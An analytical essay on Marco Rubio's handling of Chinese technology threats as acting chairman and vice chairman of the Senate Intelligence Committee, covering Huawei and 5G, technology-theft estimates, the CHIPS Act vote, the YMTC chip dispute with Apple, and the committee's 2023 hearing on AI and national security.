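# Marco Rubio on Chinese technology threats as a leader of the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2020–2025

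## The committee and Rubio's time as acting chairman, 2020

Marco Rubio, a Republican, represented Florida in the US Senate from January 2011 to January 2025, when he left to become secretary of state. On 18 May 2020 he became acting chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. After the Democrats won control of the Senate in early 2021, Mark Warner of Virginia became chairman and Rubio became vice chairman, the committee's senior member from the minority party. He remained vice chairman until he left the Senate. In both roles, he argued publicly that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China, was using technology to gain power at the expense of the United States. His examples included network equipment, stolen research, computer chips, artificial intelligence and, later, the video app TikTok.

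### How the committee works

The Senate set up the committee in 1976. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress had mostly trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. Press reports that the CIA had monitored American opponents of the Vietnam War, along with the agency's activities around elections in Chile, ended that trust. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* reprints the founding resolution, which requires members to oversee intelligence programs and make sure the agencies obey the law. The majority party gets one more seat than the minority, whatever its margin in the Senate. Members question the president's nominees for senior intelligence jobs and draft the intelligence authorization act, a yearly law that approves the agencies' funding and sets rules for them.

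The majority leader picks the committee's chairman, and the minority leader picks its vice chairman. When the chairman is away, the vice chairman presides, despite belonging to the other party. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence*, either of them may issue a subpoena that the committee has authorized, the staff works under both, and classified material may go to most outsiders only if both sides approve. Neither can open an investigation alone, because five members must first request one. The chairman's main advantage is control of the calendar. Rubio therefore probably lost less power when he went from acting chairman to vice chairman in 2021 than a senator would have in the same move on most other committees.

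Both posts also put him in the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in the House and Senate and the top member from each party on the two chambers' intelligence committees. A president who orders a covert action, an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, must normally report it in writing to both committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* allows the president to limit the report to the Gang of Eight and anyone else the president chooses. Rubio could therefore learn of an operation that most of his committee did not know about. Congress created the exception for limited reports in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013).

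Nearly all of the committee's work happens in private. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence United States Senate* (2021) counts 86 oversight hearings in 2019 and 2020, of which 5 were open. It gives the protection of "sources and methods" as the reason for this secrecy. A public account of what an agency knows can show a foreign government how the agency found out. If the committee votes to release information that the executive branch wants to keep secret, the president has five days to object, and the dispute can then go to the full Senate. When Rubio spoke about China, he had therefore read far more than his listeners, and they could not check his claims against what he had read.

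### The appointment, and the position he brought with him

Rubio became acting chairman because Richard Burr of North Carolina temporarily stepped aside. Burr told the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, of his decision on 14 May 2020, and McConnell named Rubio four days later. The FBI had seized Burr's phone while investigating shares he sold before the coronavirus crash, as Zengerle (2020) reported for Reuters in *Senator Rubio chosen as acting Intelligence Committee chairman*. Burr denied wrongdoing and said he had relied only on news reports; the Justice Department later closed its inquiry without charging him. In *McConnell Selects Senator Marco Rubio as Acting Intelligence Committee Chairman* (Office of Senator Mitch McConnell, 2020), McConnell called the job a "temporary assignment" and Rubio the natural choice because of his years on the committee. He listed China and Russia first among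 the subjects Rubio had worked on.

Rubio already had a record on Chinese technology, much of it built with Warner. In October 2018 the two urged Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, out of Canada's fifth-generation (5G) mobile network. Two letters from 2019, when Warner was vice chairman and Rubio an ordinary member, explain their thinking.

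The first letter went to Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. *Warner, Rubio Ask Intelligence Community for Public Report Detailing Chinese Participation* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2019) reproduces the text. The senators wanted an unclassified report on China's conduct in the international bodies that set technical standards for 5G. A standard specifies methods that every manufacturer has to build into its products. Companies with patents on those methods can collect fees from their competitors, and a weakness in the standard ends up in everyone's equipment. Rubio and Warner feared that Beijing was putting political pressure on these bodies and directing its large firms to act together in them. They acknowledged that the committee had only "anecdotal concerns" to go on, and asked Coats to describe the trends "if there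 is evidence of such trends".

Their second letter, of 13 June 2019, shows no such doubt. Writing to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, the senators disagreed with President Trump, the leader of Rubio's own party. Trump had just called Huawei "very dangerous" while suggesting that it might be part of a trade deal. "In no way should Huawei be used as a bargaining chip," the senators answered (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Warn Trump Admin. Against Using Huawei as Bargaining Chip*, 2019). They had in mind the administration's decision in June 2018 to lift a seven-year ban on ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, at the urging of China's president, Xi Jinping, and against the advice of Commerce Department leaders. Europeans had noticed that decision. The senators reasoned that if Washington dropped its objections to Huawei in exchange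 for better terms on something else, allies would conclude that its security warnings had never been sincere.

### Why a supplier can be a risk

The company that builds a mobile network's equipment usually services it for years and sends software updates. The network's operator installs these largely on trust because checking every line of code each time is impractical. A supplier could use that access to copy traffic or shut down part of the network, either by choice or because its government forced it to. Switching suppliers would also be slow and expensive because the operator would have to remove working equipment.

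In the SolarWinds breach, hackers got into government and corporate systems by hiding their code in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company. Warner blamed Russia for the breach at an April 2021 hearing, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021). The breach is good evidence that a trusted supplier's updates can carry an attack, but because SolarWinds was a victim and not an accomplice, it is no evidence of what Huawei intends.

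In their June letter, Rubio and Warner based their case against Huawei on what its position in a network would make possible. They did not claim to have caught the company spying, which it has always denied. They expected the danger to grow as power grids, transport and millions of household devices came to depend on 5G. This is reasonable for a system that will be in place for decades, but it leaves open how much a country should pay to avoid a harm that may never come. The senators argued that security and maintenance costs would cancel out the savings from cheap Chinese equipment. They supplied no data on this themselves, but urged the administration to show allies "compelling data".

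### A missing hearing and a new law

The committee has held an open worldwide threats hearing, at which the agency heads describe the main dangers to the country, every year since 1994 except 1999 and 2020. In its account of the period, the committee blamed the lack of a 2020 hearing on scheduling conflicts, repeated claims that witnesses were unavailable, and "an apparent general reluctance" among officials to discuss threats in public. Rubio and Warner both signed the preface. Warner was blunter at the April 2021 hearing, when he said he had been "dismayed" that the Director of National Intelligence had "refused to appear in public". Rubio said only that it was good to hold these hearings again. Warner did not name the director, and three men held the post in 2020, two of them in an acting capacity. The last of the three, John Ratcliffe, was confirmed on 21 May, three days after Rubio's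 appointment. Rubio's time as acting chairman passed without the one session at which the public could have heard the agencies questioned broadly on China.

The committee was busier behind closed doors. Over 2019 and 2020 it held nine hearings on China, North Korea, Asian geopolitics and counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies). Its members joined intelligence officials in more than a dozen briefings to private companies about economic and technological threats from Beijing. Staff also brought agency officials together with ethnic heritage groups, which had complained that the effort against Chinese spying was leading to bias and profiling.

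The most substantial public product of Rubio's chairmanship was the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021. The committee approved it by 14 votes to 1 on 3 June 2020, sixteen days after McConnell named him chairman, so much of the drafting must have preceded his appointment. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no because the bill did nothing to repair the system for declassifying old secrets, as he explained in the minority views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020). He did not object to the China provisions.

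The bill's boldest proposal was to create two 5G funds of up to $750 million each. One would pay for the development of network equipment with open, shared interfaces, so that operators could combine parts from different makers instead of depending on a single supplier. The other would help foreign countries adopt equipment that Washington considered safe. The committee also ordered a report on the influence of hostile states in the 5G standards bodies, similar to what Rubio and Warner had asked of Coats the year before.

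Congress passed the act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. Rubio placed an official explanation in the record, the Congressional Record's *Joint Explanatory Statement* (2020), and several of the sections it covers deal with Chinese technology:

- Section 601 required three agencies to report on "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely) that used or planned to use telecommunications equipment from adversaries, especially China or Russia.
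- Section 604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to assess trends in artificial intelligence and chips. The full text, in ETO AGORA's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, Division W, Title V, Section 604*, covers partner countries' export controls, the effect of a crisis over Taiwan on chip supply, and the way computing power shapes the development of AI.
- Section 605 added Chinese influence operations against American science and technology to an existing annual report. It also told the FBI to raise public awareness of such operations and to work out how to build trust with the communities that the CCP targets.
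- Section 321 ordered a review of the risks to intelligence and defense personnel if China's government exploited consumer genetic tests.

A further section, 502, funded research on advanced microelectronics for AI, though without mentioning China.

Rubio shares credit for this list with other senators. The starting text was a joint bill by him and Warner, and the assessment of AI and chips came from an amendment by Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, with Warner and two Republicans as cosponsors. Most of the sections order studies and do not ban products or restrict companies. This reflects the committee's remit, since it can direct what the agencies investigate, but others largely set the rules for the telephone industry.

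The 5G funds are an example of that limit. The committee moved them into the annual defense bill, where other committees had a say. Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December, and Congress overrode him, with the Senate voting on 1 January 2021. The law created the two funds but put no money in them, and the committee could only promise to seek some from future budgets.

### The statement of December 2020

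On 3 December 2020 Ratcliffe published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* that described China as the "greatest threat" since the Second World War. Rubio and Warner backed him the next day in a joint statement, *Warner, Rubio on National Security Threat Posed By China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2020), which opens by agreeing that no country endangers American national security more than China. The statement does not repeat his comparison with threats since the Second World War.

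The rest of the statement mentions technology only once, in a list with free speech, politics, the economy, the military and the response to COVID-19. The senators accused Beijing of a "deliberate and insidious" infiltration of American society. "Our intelligence is clear," they wrote: the CCP "will stop at nothing to exert its global dominance." They offered no example or document to support this sweeping claim about the party's intentions. Some of the evidence may well have been secret, but readers outside the committee had to take the conclusion on trust, and no agency head had defended it at an open threats hearing that year. The statement was more informative about politics, because it committed the committee's leading Republican and leading Democrat to the same view of China a month after Joe Biden's election victory. Both wanted the next government to act on that view with allies.

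Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, had responded to Ratcliffe a day before Rubio and Warner did. He too wanted the agencies to shift attention and money toward China. But he added that it was "critical not to lose sight of challenges posed by other actors", according to The Hill's *Senate Intelligence Committee leaders warn of Chinese threats to national security*. He listed Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with terrorism, global health and climate change. His concern makes most sense as a point about budgets, since an agency that moves analysts to work on China has fewer to watch other threats. Rubio and Warner ranked the threats without discussing what work the agencies should cut back as a result.

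Events soon supported Schiff's caution. News of the SolarWinds breach, which Russia carried out, broke on 13 December, nine days after the senators' statement. When Congress took up the authorization act on 21 December, Rubio said that "recent events" had made the dangers facing the country all too clear, and he named China first, then Russia, Iran and North Korea (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Rubio, Warner Applaud Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act in COVID-19 Package*, 2020).

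## Technology theft and semiconductors, from 2021

Between April 2021 and September 2022, Rubio spoke at five open hearings about China's acquisition of American technology. He first discussed theft in general. In 2022 he turned to computer chips and made specific demands of Apple and Congress.

### How the technology leaves

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript of the worldwide threats hearing on 14 April 2021, Rubio complained that China was stealing research that American taxpayers had often funded. He called this part of China's "military-civil fusion strategy", under which Beijing makes civilian technology and research available to its armed forces. He said Chinese agents were extracting information from private companies and Beijing was threatening students at American universities to make them hand over research.

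Military-civil fusion describes what China does with technology once it has it, but it matters to Rubio's case because it makes the theft of a company's secrets a military concern. Anna Puglisi, a researcher at Georgetown University, said at a later hearing that China has stated for decades that its military will use any knowledge the country acquires.

Rubio also asked in April for a "more explicit cyber-deterrence policy", under which the government would announce what behavior in cyberspace it accepts and how it will respond to anything worse. He cited the SolarWinds breach and asked his audience to imagine similar access to the power grid or the water supply. He did not say where he would draw the line. That is difficult because the SolarWinds breach was espionage, which American agencies also conduct. Minutes earlier, Rubio had described their work as gathering information that adversaries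 want to keep from them. Warner preferred international rules banning certain attacks, including attacks through software updates, much as states ban chemical weapons.

Rubio gave a fuller account of the theft on 4 August 2021, at the hearing published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Beijing's Long Arm* (2023). He named four routes:

- China hacks into networks and takes what it finds.
- It buys promising startups through venture capital funds, which hide the real owner. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, added that a seat on such a fund also shows Beijing which new companies to target.
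- It joins universities in research and then steals the results.
- It makes American companies hand over technology as a price of doing business in China.

Some of this technology transfer is legal, or starts out that way. Puglisi described a system in which a Chinese organization reports a gap in its knowledge to a central database, and officials abroad, including science diplomats, look for someone who can fill it, often a working scientist rather than a spy. Under a policy called "serve in place", China asks for help from people who live abroad and have no plans to return. Puglisi warned that the United States would fail if it looked only for intelligence officers, military technology and broken laws. If she is right, prosecution can deal with only part of the problem, and Congress also needs to set rules on investment and disclosure.

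### The argument from secret access

Rubio opened his August speech by explaining why the public should believe the committee. He said its members regularly read some of the government's most sensitive intelligence, so when they take the lead on China, even in areas outside their usual work such as universities and industrial policy, it should send the public a "powerful message".

The argument has some force, because members of both parties had seen the material and come to similar conclusions. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, said he had not understood how far Beijing would go, by legal or illegal means, until he sat through the committee's hearings. But the members had relied on the same agencies, so a mistake by those agencies could have misled them all. Rubio's own examples that day were also public knowledge. Marriott had fired an employee for liking a post about Tibet, and Apple had removed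 an app that Hong Kong protesters used.

The case on technology could also be made from public sources. Puglisi's research used Chinese-language documents that anyone could obtain. At the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022), held on 11 May, the China analyst James Mulvenon said that China's industrial plans, patents, company records and military purchasing notices were all public, though in Chinese. Rubio told the same hearing that Beijing's ultimate goal was "really not that big a secret". He could therefore have backed many of his warnings with documents that his listeners could check.

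### The $300–600 billion estimate

In August 2021 Rubio said that China steals between $300 billion and $600 billion of American technology and intellectual property a year. He gave no source, but Warner had used that range a few minutes earlier and credited the FBI. Bill Evanina, who had led the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, then gave the same range as the previous year's loss from known thefts. None of the three named a study or explained how the range was calculated.

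The figures also varied. Evanina converted the range into $4,000 to $6,000 for each American family of four, but with about 330 million Americans it comes to roughly $3,600 to $7,200. In March 2022, Warner put the theft at close to $500 billion a year and attributed the figure to the FBI director.

More basically, nobody said what the estimate measures. A company whose design China copies still has the design, so its loss could mean the cost of the research, the sales it later misses or the value of the design to the thief. These amounts can be very different. Some thefts may be worth little because the thief cannot use what he took. Mulvenon said China recruits foreign experts partly because a stolen blueprint leaves out the know-how needed to apply it. It is also unclear whether the total includes technology that companies gave up legally in joint ventures.

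The estimate is therefore too weak to support Rubio's claim that China was carrying out the biggest illegal transfer of wealth between nations in history. Case counts are firmer evidence that the problem is large, because it is clear what they measure. Warner reported that the FBI had more than 2,000 investigations connected to the Chinese government and opened a new one every ten hours. He added that in 80 percent of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions, the alleged conduct would benefit the Chinese state. These counts partly reflect where investigators choose to look, and not every investigation leads to a conviction.

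### Companies as targets

At the worldwide threats hearing on 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rubio spoke only briefly about technology. CQ Congressional Transcripts' *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2022) records him accusing America's adversaries in general of stealing research, data and whole industries. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the broadest, most active and most persistent cyber-espionage threat to American government and private networks.

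On 21 September 2022, Rubio said in *Vice Chairman Marco Rubio Opening Remarks* (2022) that foreign spies used to concentrate on state secrets, but that private firms and universities now hold some of the most valuable information. He argued that the government's defenses had not adapted to this change. He did not give a count showing that spies target companies more often than governments.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2022) had released a bipartisan report on the subject the day before. Rubio said the committee's inquiry of more than a year found confusion about the mission of the NCSC, the center that coordinates the government's work against foreign spies. The center also lacked staff and money and was not fully meeting its legal duties. He wanted the FBI to do more to warn companies and universities. This was among his most useful work on technology theft, because it dealt with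 failures that Congress could fix and did not depend on any estimate of China's gains.

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had still not kept pace with Chinese technology theft, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). They asked for more resources to protect American AI companies. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith argued, much as Rubio had, that much of the most sensitive technology was once in government laboratories and classified programs, but a great deal of it now belongs to private AI labs, chip plants and data centers.

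### Threat inflation and suspicion of Chinese Americans

John Glaser, director of foreign policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the April 2021 hearing was bound to exaggerate because the senators were asking intelligence agencies about future threats, and the agencies' own importance depended on the answer. Responsible Statecraft's *Intel honchos join Senators on the China threat bandwagon* (2021), which quoted him, accepted that China was a serious technological and economic competitor but denied that the threat was existential. It argued that exaggerating the threat would encourage an arms race and make it harder to work with Beijing on health and climate change.

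Glaser's point is a reason to check the agencies' claims, though it does not show that any particular one is false. It also applies to the August hearing, where Evanina, a former counterintelligence chief, called China an "existential threat". Rubio went further in May 2022, describing China as the greatest challenge the country had ever faced because the Soviet Union had been a military rival but never an industrial or commercial one. That difference makes the competition with China broader, but not necessarily more dangerous than a nuclear standoff.

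Dewey Murdick, who directed Puglisi's research center at Georgetown, took a more measured view at the May hearing. He doubted that China's only aim was to destroy the United States, and thought that believing so would limit American options. He also said that scholars at Peking University thought China was ahead in some AI products, such as facial recognition, but behind in AI chips, algorithms and original research. Rubio mentioned no such weaknesses in his opening statements at the five hearings.

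Rubio and Warner were more careful when they spoke about Chinese Americans. Rubio, whose parents came from Cuba, said blaming Chinese Americans for the CCP would be as unfair as blaming Cuban Americans for the Cuban government. He added that the party's biggest opponents were Chinese. Warner said racist talk helped Beijing, and he wanted law enforcement to reach out to Chinese American communities.

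Despite these assurances about the senators' intentions, the resulting rules can still harm people. Evanina told the August hearing that Chinese nationals were not a threat, but later said that a student in America with a sick grandmother in China would do whatever China's security ministry asked. By that reasoning, almost any Chinese student with family at home could fall under suspicion. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, urged the committee to be "really careful" about excluding such students, especially undergraduates who do no research.

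Rubio's own proposal raised the same difficulty. AJOT's *Rubio wants more guardrails for research funds in China bill* describes an amendment he offered to a research-funding bill in 2021. It would have required intelligence agencies and the FBI to certify that no recipient was susceptible to foreign threats, and would have excluded anyone who had taken support from the Chinese government. When senators later proposed a separate research-security measure, some groups objected that it could increase discrimination against Asian Americans and Chinese nationals, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. Rubio's ban on Chinese government support was based on funding rather than ancestry, but the "susceptible" test was riskier because an official could decide that having relatives in China was enough to fail it. Puglisi's alternative was to require researchers to report participation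 in any foreign talent program, whatever the country.

### The case for chips and the 2022 vote

In August 2021, Rubio asked whether China had tried to manipulate opinion about COVID-19, why it wanted Americans' genetic data, and whether it could turn American companies into its lobbyists. He did not ask about chips, but Pottinger discussed them in reply to other senators. Pottinger said that machine learning, synthetic biology and future mobile networks all depend on advanced semiconductors, and that Taiwan made most of the best ones. He said China had spent well over $100 billion trying to match Taiwan and had failed, so it was now expanding production of older types. He estimated that a smartphone might contain ten chips, of which perhaps one is cutting-edge, and said that most American military equipment runs on older designs. If China came to dominate the market for older chips, it could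 threaten to cut off supply.

Pottinger called himself a "free-market guy" but wanted subsidies for American chip factories. He also wanted tighter export controls, which limit the sale of certain goods and know-how abroad. In 2020 Washington had widened a rule that applies these controls to some chips made abroad with American technology. The change cut Huawei off from high-end supplies.

Congress took up subsidies the next summer in the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered $52.7 billion for chip production and research. The Senate passed it by 64 votes to 33 on 27 July 2022, with Rubio voting no (Congressional Record, 2022). Seventeen Republicans voted yes, including five on Rubio's committee. Most of the committee, including Warner, supported the bill, but James Risch and Tom Cotton also voted no. Senators who had seen the same intelligence on China thus disagreed about how to respond.

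Rubio agreed with the bill's purpose. He told Fox Business in *Marco Rubio warns chips bill has loopholes that benefit China* (2022) that American factories could not compete with subsidized Chinese ones unless the government helped. But he objected that the Commerce Department could still allow companies that took the money to build chips in China, and that the bill had weakened protections against theft, so China would have more research to steal. He had filed two amendments on 21 July, according to the Congressional Record (2022). The Senate ordered both to "lie on the table", which means they would wait until someone called them up.

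Two weeks after voting against the chips bill, Rubio defended his vote to chip executives in Kissimmee, Florida. He said big chip companies had weakened the security rules to suit their business, as Florida Politics reported in *Marco Rubio defends vote against chips bill* (2022). His Democratic opponent in that year's election, Val Demings, supported the act but wanted Congress to pass another law on security.

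Other senators shared both of his concerns. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, told the Senate that some colleagues wrongly believed the package included his research-security measure, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee. John Cornyn of Texas had worried in May that companies would use the subsidies to expand in China. Both senators still voted for the bill. The United States made only about 12 percent of the world's chips, down from 40 percent, so they could reasonably decide to start building and add protections later. Rubio's warning about theft is also a stronger argument against the research money than against the factory money, because research is easier to steal than a factory.

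### Apple and YMTC

Rubio had more success with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese state-owned company that makes the memory chips phones use to store files and photos. In March 2022, news reports said that Apple might use YMTC's chips in its next iPhone. Rubio (2022) called the idea "unacceptable" in a letter to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. He wrote that YMTC had close links to China's military and served Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to overtake the United States in advanced industries. He also cited a White House report warning that YMTC might soon make more than twice as many memory wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) as Intel. Rubio argued that if YMTC flooded the market with subsidized chips, American and allied producers would have to shrink or close.

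At the May hearing, Rubio asked what danger such a chip would pose inside a phone. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, briefly mentioned "backdoors" without explaining how one would work in a memory chip. She was more worried that American engineers would go to work for YMTC. The economic argument was better supported because it rested on subsidies and production capacity that outsiders could examine.

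In July a bipartisan group of senators asked the Commerce Department to put YMTC on its Entity List, which effectively bars American companies from supplying a firm with technology. Warner was among them, according to The Irish Times' *US lawmakers warn Apple on using Chinese group's chips in new iPhone* (2022). Apple acknowledged in September that it was considering the chips. Rubio and Warner, joined by Cornyn and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, then asked Haines for a public report on YMTC. In their letter, included in Warner's office's *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents* (2022), they put the company's subsidies at nearly $24 billion and asked the agencies to examine its military links and whether it was helping Huawei evade sanctions. They opposed a deal even if Apple used the chips only in phones for other markets, because such a large order would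 still strengthen YMTC. The Biden administration blacklisted YMTC later that year. Schumer claims credit for pressing for this in his office's *Schumer demands Apple reject Chinese military-linked chips*, but Rubio had publicly asked for it in March.

Despite the blacklist, Apple was negotiating by July 2026 to buy chips from YMTC and another Chinese memory maker, CXMT, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). Demand from makers of AI processors had caused a global memory shortage, and in June Apple had raised the prices of its Macs and iPads. The Entity List restricts American companies' sales to YMTC but not their purchases from it, so seven senators from both parties asked Apple to promise not to use either company's chips in any product worldwide, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked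 Chips*. They also asked about claims that Apple was lobbying the Trump administration, which Rubio had left the Senate to join, against restrictions on Chinese chips. Rubio had warned in 2022 that YMTC would flood the market with cheap memory. By 2026 memory was instead scarce and expensive, which made it more costly for Apple to refuse a Chinese supplier.

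## Artificial intelligence in the committee's hearings, 2023–2024

Rubio first raised artificial intelligence as vice chairman at the worldwide threats hearing in April 2021. According to the committee's published transcript, he warned that America's adversaries use AI and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), among other tools, "completely unrestrained" by law or morality. He had just listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and global terrorism as the main threats, and he did not distinguish among them.

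The claim is too broad when applied to China. The military scholar Benjamin Jensen (2023) pointed out to the committee, in *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that Beijing by then required generative AI, which produces text and images, to follow socialist thought. But that rule protects the party's control of information and does not show that the Chinese military accepts any limits.

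On 8 March 2023 Rubio described AI as one part of the United States' rivalry with China, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). He divided the rivalry into five areas: military, diplomatic, economic, scientific and informational. He placed AI under science, with quantum computing, precision medicine and control of personal data. He also said that the greatest threat to America "is not another country"; he was more worried that the United States would fail to understand how the world was changing and to adapt its policies. This is consistent with his statement in May 2022 that China was the country's greatest challenge ever, because most of the changes he wanted were responses to rivalry with China.

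Rubio blamed the failure to adapt on complacency, officials with outdated ideas, companies invested in foreign supply chains, and a public used to cheap Chinese goods and TikTok videos. He did not say what adapting to AI would involve. Haines, the intelligence director, told the same hearing that China's long-term growth would keep slowing and that Xi Jinping was probably worried about whether China could develop new technology at home.

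Rubio was unsure whether Congress was doing enough about AI and quantum computing. "I don't know if we're investing enough in those capabilities," he said at an intelligence conference in Maryland on 13 July 2023, according to MeriTalk. He also doubted that anyone could hold AI back, because he couldn't think of any innovation the United States had ever contained, according to ClearanceJobs' *Its Not the Booty Dances Its the Data Bytes and Disinformation* (2023).

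### The hearing of 19 September 2023

Two months later the committee held what Axios called a rare open hearing, on AI and national security. The witnesses were Jensen, who taught at the Marine Corps University; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI; and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. Warner opened by calling for safeguards. Rubio arrived late from a phone call and spoke briefly about three concerns, which appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

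Rubio asked how a government can regulate a technology that crosses borders and that no country monopolizes. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, later gave the example of watermarks (hidden marks of origin) in AI-made images, which Congress could require of American companies but not of developers in the United Arab Emirates, who had released their own model.

Rubio also feared that AI would displace far more workers than globalization and automation had. He thought it could reach professions that education had so far protected, and he pointed to the Hollywood strike, which he attributed partly to writers' and actors' fear of replacement. At the July conference he had predicted trouble for people earning $300,000 to $400,000 a year. He was inconsistent about whether this was a security problem, saying first that it had "national security implications" and moments later that it was "not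 a national security matter". When Angus King, a Maine independent, raised the subject, Ding said that severe job losses could divide a country politically and thereby weaken its security. He added that such technologies usually take decades to change productivity, which would give governments time to respond.

### Whether a country can afford limits

The concern that Rubio stressed most was about war. He put it as a question, but it contains an argument:

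1. An AI "general" could make decisions faster than human commanders, and perhaps more accurately.
2. The United States might limit its use of such systems for moral reasons.
3. An adversary might accept no limits.
4. The adversary could then act with a speed and precision that American forces could not match.
5. The United States may therefore be unable to afford its limits, even if the moral reasons for them are good.

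Rubio said that keeping the limits "may still be the right thing to do," though he worried about the consequences. In his opening and later questions, he referred only to "an adversary" and did not name China, while Warner asked about China repeatedly. Rubio's argument would apply equally to Russia or any other rival with capable AI.

Its first step is true of some weapons. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, noted that ships already carry defenses that can identify and fire at an incoming threat faster than a person could decide to. A navy that required human approval for each shot might lose the ship. Commanding a whole campaign is much harder. LeCun said that the language models of 2023 could not plan and were too unreliable for defense work, although Jensen thought they could already help officers define a problem. LeCun's objection is much weaker now, because by late 2026 AI agents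 often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Speed can also be a disadvantage. Jensen had run crisis exercises for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body concerned with weapons of mass destruction, and found that players tended to speed up when they would have done better to slow down. He said Washington and Moscow had used a text link rather than a telephone for their Cold War hotline because writing made leaders deliberate. Yet in his written testimony he warned that armies slow to update their AI models would suffer "quick deaths on the future battlefield". The two views are compatible because a fast system helps a ship's crew under missile attack but may push a president toward a war that another day of talks could have prevented.

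Rubio never said which limits he meant, and his argument holds for only some of them. Ron Wyden wanted companies to test AI for bias in housing and health care, which would not slow the military's use of AI. The military was also less constrained than Rubio implied. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, read the Pentagon's existing policy as permitting weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Ding argued that sensible rules for civilian AI could speed up its adoption in the long run, because people are more willing to use systems they trust.

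Rubio also treated the adversary's behavior as fixed, although governments can sometimes agree to limit a weapon. Warner mentioned chemical weapons, whose use is punished more heavily than shooting someone. An agreement on military AI would be harder to verify because software is easy to copy and hide. Rubio's concern therefore applies most to fast battlefield systems that an enemy could build in secret, and much less to rules on commercial AI.

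### A war started on bad advice

Rubio used his one round of questions to describe a different danger, that AI could lead an authoritarian leader to start a disastrous war. He said that every war begins with someone's judgment that it can succeed. Officials in authoritarian states win promotion by telling leaders what they want to hear, so their reports may exaggerate the army's strength or play down the enemy's. If the government feeds those reports to an AI system, the system may calculate that "now is the time to invade". Rubio added that the system would not have to be the most advanced in the world to do this.

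Jensen agreed that the risk was real and hoped for private talks with authoritarian governments, but he worried more about leaders misjudging a war without AI. He gave the example of Vladimir Putin, whom he described as reading imperial Russian history in a mansion before gambling on Ukraine. Jensen thought that models that brought in more data might even make such decisions steadier. That would require rulers to let the models use accurate data, which Rubio doubted they would do.

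Ding took the question to be about military accidents and said democracies have them too. He recalled that an American warship using the Aegis combat system, which tracks and identifies targets, had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 (he said the 1990s), killing about 300 people. He also said China had a decent safety record in aviation and civil nuclear power despite its closed political system. So authoritarian rule may make errors more likely, but not certain.

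Rubio's scenario is in tension with his opening argument. If flattering data would mislead an authoritarian government's AI, then using it without limits could be a handicap. Both fears can still be justified, because the systems would rely on different information. A missile-defense computer uses radar, while a system that estimates whether an invaded population will resist relies on reports from officials who have a reason to please their superiors. An adversary could therefore fight faster than the United States and still be more likely to start a war it would lose.

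Some limits make an AI system more accurate. Independent testing and human review may slow an analyst down, but they can catch the errors that Rubio feared in Beijing or Moscow. He came close to this point in his last question, when he asked how American agencies should use AI in analysis so that policymakers get accurate results and also weigh human considerations. Ding advised keeping a person involved in every such system. Jensen later told Wyden that someone should certify each model and attach a confidence level to its conclusions, as analysts already do.

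### Ding's case against overrating China

Ding wanted the committee to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities". In his written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he distinguished a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, which he called diffusion. He thought diffusion mattered more for long-term growth and that China was much worse at it than at invention.

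He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into invention and diffusion, then averaged each country's rank in each group. China's average for invention was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018, American firms were more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing. China had 29 universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159.

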